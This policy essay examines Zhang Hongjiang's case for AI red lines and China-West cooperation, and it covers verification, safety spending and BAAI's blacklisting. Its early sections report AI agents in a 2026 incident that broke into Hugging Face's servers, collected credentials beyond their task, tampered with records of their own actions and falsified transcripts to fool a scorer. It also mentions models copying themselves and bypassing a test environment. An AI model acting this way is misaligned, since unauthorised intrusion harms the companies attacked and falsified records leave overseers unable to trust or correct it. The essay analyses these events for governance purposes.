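Zhang told Yicai in September 2026 that the break-in was a sign that AI may have crossed some red lines. The Chinese version of the interview, by Cheng, has a subheading that says AI has crossed them, but the text below it is as cautious as the English version. Zhang named no particular lines in either version. The absence of malice worried him most, but it doesn't affect whether a line was crossed, because none of the five lines in the Beijing statement depends on motive. Some Chinese commentators treated the break-in as another case of dangerous American AI, according to ChinaTalk, while Zhang drew a lesson about AI in general.

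The red line on power-seeking fits the agents' behaviour best. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. If "unduly" means without permission, these agents crossed the line, and some had noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. The line makes no exception for limited goals, so it applies even though the agents seem to have wanted the access in order to cheat on a test.

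On balance, the agents crossed the cyberattack line as well. The known damage at Hugging Face was limited and hardly amounted to a serious financial loss. But the line forbids the ability to cause such a loss, and a group of agents with control over a company's servers could probably have caused one by deleting or selling data. Whether they acted "autonomously" is debatable, because people had told them to hack something, though nobody had told them to hack Hugging Face.

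The evidence of deception is weaker. Agents tried hard to tamper with the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. But the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. If they had fooled the scorer, OpenAI would have overestimated their hacking ability, whereas regulators worry most about underestimates. This does not amount to consistent deception about the other red lines, although successful deception is what an investigation of this kind would be most likely to miss.

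The weapons line doesn't apply. METR's main findings don't include agents copying themselves or training successors, so the first line probably wasn't crossed. However, OpenAI says the agents achieved much more together than any of them could have alone. Somebody could argue that the group was a new, more capable AI system created without approval, but that reading would stretch the statement's wording a long way, and the scientists in Beijing probably weren't thinking of such a case.

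On a fair reading, two lines have been crossed, so Zhang's "some" is accurate. The Venice proposals might have prevented the July attack. Any safety case for the tests would have assumed that the agents couldn't reach the internet or each other, and that assumption had failed by late May, when an OpenAI team noticed them doing both. An automatic check that triggered a shutdown would have stopped the runs about six weeks before the attack. The Venice statement also warned of unpredictable risks when many AI systems interact, but it discussed them under monitoring after release, and the main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

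### Vague, already crossed and not binding

Critics can fairly say that the lines are too vague to enforce. The World Economic Forum (2025), which cites the Beijing statement as a similar idea, gives "breaking into computer systems" as an example of a red line. That wording has no threshold of harm, and the July agents plainly crossed it. The Beijing wording could lead to long legal disputes over "serious" and "equivalent". Laws are full of such words, but regulators and courts define them. The scientists knew that their lines also needed defining, and asked for methods of measurement to be ready before there was any meaningful risk of a crossing. That was a good answer in 2024, but it is weaker after July 2026 because the risk arrived before the measures were agreed.

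Another complaint is that current models already cross the lines, so the lines can't mark anything very dangerous. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves, one from Meta in 50% of trials and one from Alibaba in 90%. The researchers had told the models to do this, so one could say that people approved and assisted, but the models had the ability and no catastrophe followed. Part of the reply is that a rule can still be useful after it is broken. States have used chemical weapons despite the treaty against them, and the treaty still gives other states grounds to respond.

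The Fudan result suggests that the first red line is in the wrong place. Copying a file is easy for any program with access to it. A copy becomes dangerous when it can spread to computers whose owners never agreed to host it and keep running when people try to remove it. A line drawn there would separate laboratory tests from emergencies. Governments might be willing to shut down a system that crossed it, but they are unlikely to track down every copy of a popular free model just because it copied itself in a test.

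The red lines are also not binding, although Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented them in Beijing, according to FAR.AI. Zhang would answer that the list was always meant as a draft for governments. A draft has some value, because officials can argue over existing wording instead of starting from nothing. The World Economic Forum has also used the idea, so it has spread beyond the people who signed the statement.

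OpenAI's response in July shows what the missing law would change. The company deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access, which comes close to the shutdown the Oxford scientists wanted. But OpenAI chose to do this itself, and it kept the model. Greenblatt estimates that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. On a strict reading of the Oxford rule, a government would have had to order every copy of both models terminated.

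## His case for cooperation between China and the West

OpenAI chose to lock its prototype away after the July 2026 break-in, and it could have chosen otherwise. Zhang doesn't want the world to depend on such choices. He wants countries to supervise advanced AI together, a case he made briefly in his March 2024 speech and more fully in his September 2026 interview with Yicai. In outline:

1. An AI catastrophe would cross borders, wherever the system came from.
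2. No country or company will hold back alone, because a rival would catch up.
3. When human survival is at risk, national interests must give way.

Zhang concludes that countries need a shared system of oversight that puts safety ahead of competition. According to Liu's summary of the speech, he called for joint work on technology, legislation and governance. He said cooperation between the world's scientists and policymakers was the most important condition for avoiding disaster.

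Human extinction would affect every country, and smaller harms could also cross borders. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports a warning from China's minister of state security that advanced American models could endanger Chinese infrastructure. It also reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed a British government test environment in August 2026.

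The second premise is too absolute, because companies do sometimes hold back, especially when they have little to lose by it. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its next model and Alibaba kept its most powerful one closed. But Thorbecke also cites an analysis of 857 model releases, in which developers provided a safety report for only 3.6%, or about 31. Zhang needs only the weaker claim that companies won't reliably hold back when a large commercial lead is at stake.

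The third premise is stronger than the argument requires. Even a purely selfish government would want to avoid extinction, because survival is a national interest. Thorbecke expects appeals to self-interest to achieve more than a top-down accord, and notes that the Chinese Communist Party has little reason to tolerate machines that threaten its grip on power.

### Zero-sum thinking

Zhang calls it short-sighted to treat AI as a zero-sum contest, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. A country that thinks only about its lead over a rival ignores the risk of a disaster that would destroy them both.

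Zhang is right that a race that risks extinction isn't zero-sum, but cooperation doesn't follow automatically. Two countries can both prefer mutual restraint to a race and still race, because each fears being the only one to stop. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and he describes it well in his second premise.

Whether the countries can escape a race depends on what their leaders believe about winning. Leaders who think the first country to build superintelligence will control it have a reason to race whatever their rival does, while those who think the winner would also lose control will hold back given good evidence that the rival is doing the same. A government that rejects Zhang's case for the danger therefore has little reason to accept his case for cooperation. According to Yicai's Chinese version of the interview, President Trump has repeatedly called slowing AI down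 a hoax. Zhang replied that such disagreements were normal, and that researchers were worried about where rapid progress would lead rather than about today's models.

### The nuclear comparison

The Beijing statement took the Cold War as its precedent. Gardels writes in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that in 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet, and that about thirty did so in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. He credits the conferences that followed with influencing several arms treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

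Zhang is more cautious about the parallel. He told Yicai that AI is harder to police than nuclear technology for two reasons. Nuclear tests and facilities leave physical traces that satellites and earthquake sensors can detect, whereas an AI model is software. Also, only a few state institutions carry out nuclear tests, while many companies build advanced models and compete for profit and market dominance.

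The point about traces holds for a finished model, which fits on a few disks, but less so for training, which takes a data centre full of chips for the largest models. In the Oxford statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), Zhang and the other signatories ask governments to monitor large data centres. But a satellite picture can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

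Competition between companies is another difference, although every company is subject to some government's laws. If the US and Chinese governments agreed on rules, they could impose them on most of the leading developers, but they would have much less control over people who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

Dong (2025) adds in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that a bomb's blast and fallout are measurable, but experts don't agree on which AI danger is the greatest. No instrument can detect an "undue" increase in a model's influence the way an earthquake sensor can detect a nuclear test.

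Zhang also uses nuclear power as an analogy, citing Chernobyl. Reactors raise a different problem from weapons, since a country has good reason to prevent a meltdown whatever its neighbours do but will usually limit its weapons only if its rivals do the same. AI raises both problems. Governments can be expected to guard against accidents for their own sake, but they will want something in return for giving up a military or economic advantage.

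### Checking a rival's claims

If China and the United States agreed not to train models above a certain size without a safety case, each would want to know that the other had declared all its large training runs and released the same model it tested, and that the promised safeguards were working.

IDAIS's Venice statement proposes three means of verification: independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Regulators would first use them to check companies at home. States could later use them to check each other, including each other's declarations of large training runs. The methods would have to protect developers' secrets. The scientists also wanted an international body that would bring national safety authorities together and, over time, set standards for verification.

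An undeclared training run would be the hardest thing to catch. Auditors can inspect only what they know about, and a software log covers only the computers that keep it. Chips that reported on their own use would help, but Chinese engineers might suspect a back door in an American design, and Americans might suspect one in a Chinese design. Such suspicions are already doing damage. Xiao Qian's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) recounts that a Chinese state database reported a "backdoor vulnerability" in Anthropic's Claude and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using it. To address this kind of distrust, the Venice statement calls for international teams to develop verification methods and try to break them, with money from many governments and philanthropists.

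Verification is meant to reduce the need for trust, which many people think the race leaves no room for. The Venice statement points out that verification has helped hostile states reach agreements before. But rivals first need some trust to develop the methods together.

The scientists asked states to treat safety as a separate area of cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over capabilities. Safety and capabilities can only be partly separated. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and American policymakers worry that technical cooperation could strengthen Chinese capabilities with military uses, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Incident reporting reveals less about the technology, and Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's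 security centre, suggests starting with emergency contact points in each government so that neither mistakes a malfunction for an attack.

### How much to spend on safety

At the March 2024 panel, Zhang said that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear plant equipment goes into safety. According to Bit Wise's translation, he had heard the figure at a closed-door meeting and believed it, but gave no source. In September 2026, he recalled a Berkeley professor asking at the Oxford dialogue what share of nuclear plant research money went to safety. In Yicai's Chinese version, the reporter suggested 95%, and Zhang replied that a nuclear plant simply must not fail. The English version includes only the claim that safety receives the majority.

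The professor was probably Stuart Russell or Dawn Song, the two Berkeley professors who signed the Oxford statement, and Zhang may have heard the figure at the Oxford meeting. The figure does not appear in any of the three IDAIS statements he signed, and without a source it is only anecdotal.

It would also be hard to interpret even if it were right. Engineers could count most work on a reactor's cooling, containment and controls as safety research, which would make the share high almost by definition. AI developers could raise their own share by relabelling ordinary reliability work. Any minimum share would need an agreed definition of safety research and someone to check the accounts.

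| Where the figure appears | Share for safety | Safety spending per $1 of other research |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang on nuclear plant equipment, March 2024 | 95% | $19 |
| Zhang on AI, March 2024 | 10% or 15% | 11 or 18 cents |
| Oxford statement, October 2023 | At least one third of leading developers' AI research | 50 cents |
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | At least one third of developers' and government funders' AI research | 50 cents |

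Zhang's own suggestion for AI was less than half of what he had called for earlier that month by signing the Beijing statement. He phrased it as a question to a general audience, so he may have meant it as a minimum that nobody could call unreasonable. He may also have signed the statement without agreeing with every number in it.

The Venice statement, as IDAIS issued it, calls for global safety and verification funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research. The version Gardels printed sets a target of a third. In 2026 Zhang said that safety research was far from adequately funded and that testing models deserved more resources than extending their abilities. He gave no figure for AI, but his comparison, taken literally, would mean more than half for testing.

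### Who defines the danger

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others and nobody can be kept from benefiting. Protection from extinction fits this definition. Such goods tend to be underfunded because every country benefits no matter which one pays. This is the best economic argument for Zhang's position, and it explains why the Oxford and Venice statements both call AI safety a "global public good".

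Dong interprets the phrase differently, arguing that defining AI risk has become a contest for power. In her view, Americans emphasise existential risk from the most advanced models, which makes Silicon Valley both the source of the danger and an indispensable partner in controlling it. Europeans emphasise ethics, which they have experience regulating. China's talk of a global public good challenges Western dominance. She concludes that a single framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and that different systems of governance should compete and learn from each other.

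This is partly true. Xue Lan was the lead drafter of a Chinese paper that called AI safety a global public good in July 2024, two months before Venice. But Western scientists had already signed a statement using the phrase in Oxford the previous October, so it isn't simply a Chinese slogan. A definition can serve somebody's interests and still be correct. Dong accepts that solid technical research and emergency plans are needed however people define the risks.

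Competing systems of governance work well when failures stay local. If one country's rules on chatbots for children fail, others can learn from the mistake. Nobody could learn from a failure that ended in extinction, so Zhang has the better argument on the worst risks. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the Venice scientists asked countries to recognise each other's safety rules rather than adopt identical ones.

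### The blacklisting of BAAI

On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhang's institute, BAAI, on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. It added 80 organisations that day, according to BIS's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the department accused BAAI and another Beijing organisation of seeking American goods to support China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence.

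Chen reported in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation* that BAAI called the decision a mistake and demanded that Washington reverse it. BAAI described itself as non-governmental and said it had released about 200 open models. Cheng (2025) reported in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* that the institute also cited its part in international safety dialogues. Its independence is questionable, since Singer and colleagues describe it as government-backed, but government backing doesn't prove military work. A listing requires only "reasonable cause to believe", which is well short of proof. A committee of US government departments can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department could block BAAI's request.

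American companies need a licence to supply a listed organisation with US products or services. The rule doesn't stop scientists from meeting or signing a statement together, but it would hinder the joint work on chips and software that verification needs, and it gives American researchers a reason to avoid listed organisations. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that the listing would make cooperation on AI risks harder. BAAI had other partners, including Singapore, which worked with it on testing models for weaknesses.

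### The US–China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Their governments had last held one in May 2024, under President Biden. Xiao saw signs of convergence in the summer of 2026, because Trump had issued an order and a memorandum on AI security and Xi had devoted part of a major speech to keeping AI under human control. But she also described growing distrust, as the US was considering sanctions on Chinese AI companies and China had not yet published a clear agenda. She called the main obstacles "less technical than political". That seems right for emergency contacts and incident reports, but detecting a secret training run is still a hard technical problem.

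The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. China's account of the AI discussion was a single line about improving coordination, preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, according to Thorbecke. Trump said he and Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

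MIRI records that Xi and Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more military activity, but it is still a promise about military decisions, with no announced way to check it. Zhang wants the companies that build the models to be supervised, but neither government announced any such supervision in Shenzhen.

### How much influence Zhang has

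No government has to follow a scientists' statement, so the case for Zhang's influence depends on whether officials listen. Some have had the chance to hear him. In 2024 he spoke at the China Development Forum, which describes itself as a platform that serves central decision-making, and the deputy director of the cabinet research centre behind it chaired his session. Senior officials also welcomed the red lines in Beijing, but the IDAIS organisers' account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, doesn't name them or say which scientists spoke. A participant quoted in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* said that governments including China's had drawn on IDAIS statements in making policy.

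Chinese documents give this some support. The Straits Times reports that in September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting, an official safety framework warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. These risks overlap with two of the red lines, but that proves little because the ideas were common among safety researchers long before.

The evidence is better for the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. A document from its launch in Paris in February 2025 calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for early-warning thresholds, both of which appear in the Venice statement. Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped build the association: Yao, Xue, Zeng Yi and the former diplomat Fu Ying. All four had signed the Beijing and Venice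 statements, so they very probably brought the ideas to the association.

Zhang isn't among the four, and his connection is indirect. BAAI is a member of the association, and Singer and colleagues trace the first public sign of a Chinese safety institute to a panel at BAAI's conference in June 2024, where several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea. CnAISDA is also a limited achievement, since in mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its main job was to represent China abroad.

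| Person | Role in IDAIS | Other international work | Links to Chinese policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Hongjiang | Signed three statements | Speaks at business and policy forums | Founding chairman of BAAI; speaker at the China Development Forum |
| Andrew Yao | Co-founder | Co-wrote an article in *Science* on extreme AI risks | A leader of CnAISDA; received a public letter of praise from Xi |
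| Ya-Qin Zhang | Co-founder | Senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report | Panellist at the same China Development Forum |
| Zeng Yi | Signed three of the first four statements | Briefed the UN Security Council; sat on a UN advisory body | A leader of CnAISDA; member of a national AI governance committee |

Yao and Zeng have more formal access to government than Zhang Hongjiang, and Ya-Qin Zhang has done more to shape the dialogues. MIRI's collection of Chinese statements on AI governance quotes Yao, Zeng and Xue but not Zhang Hongjiang. His advantage is probably in business, where he has spent much of his career. The companies that would have to accept supervision may take the idea more seriously from him than from a professor, though there is no direct evidence that he has changed a company's behaviour or a government's policy.
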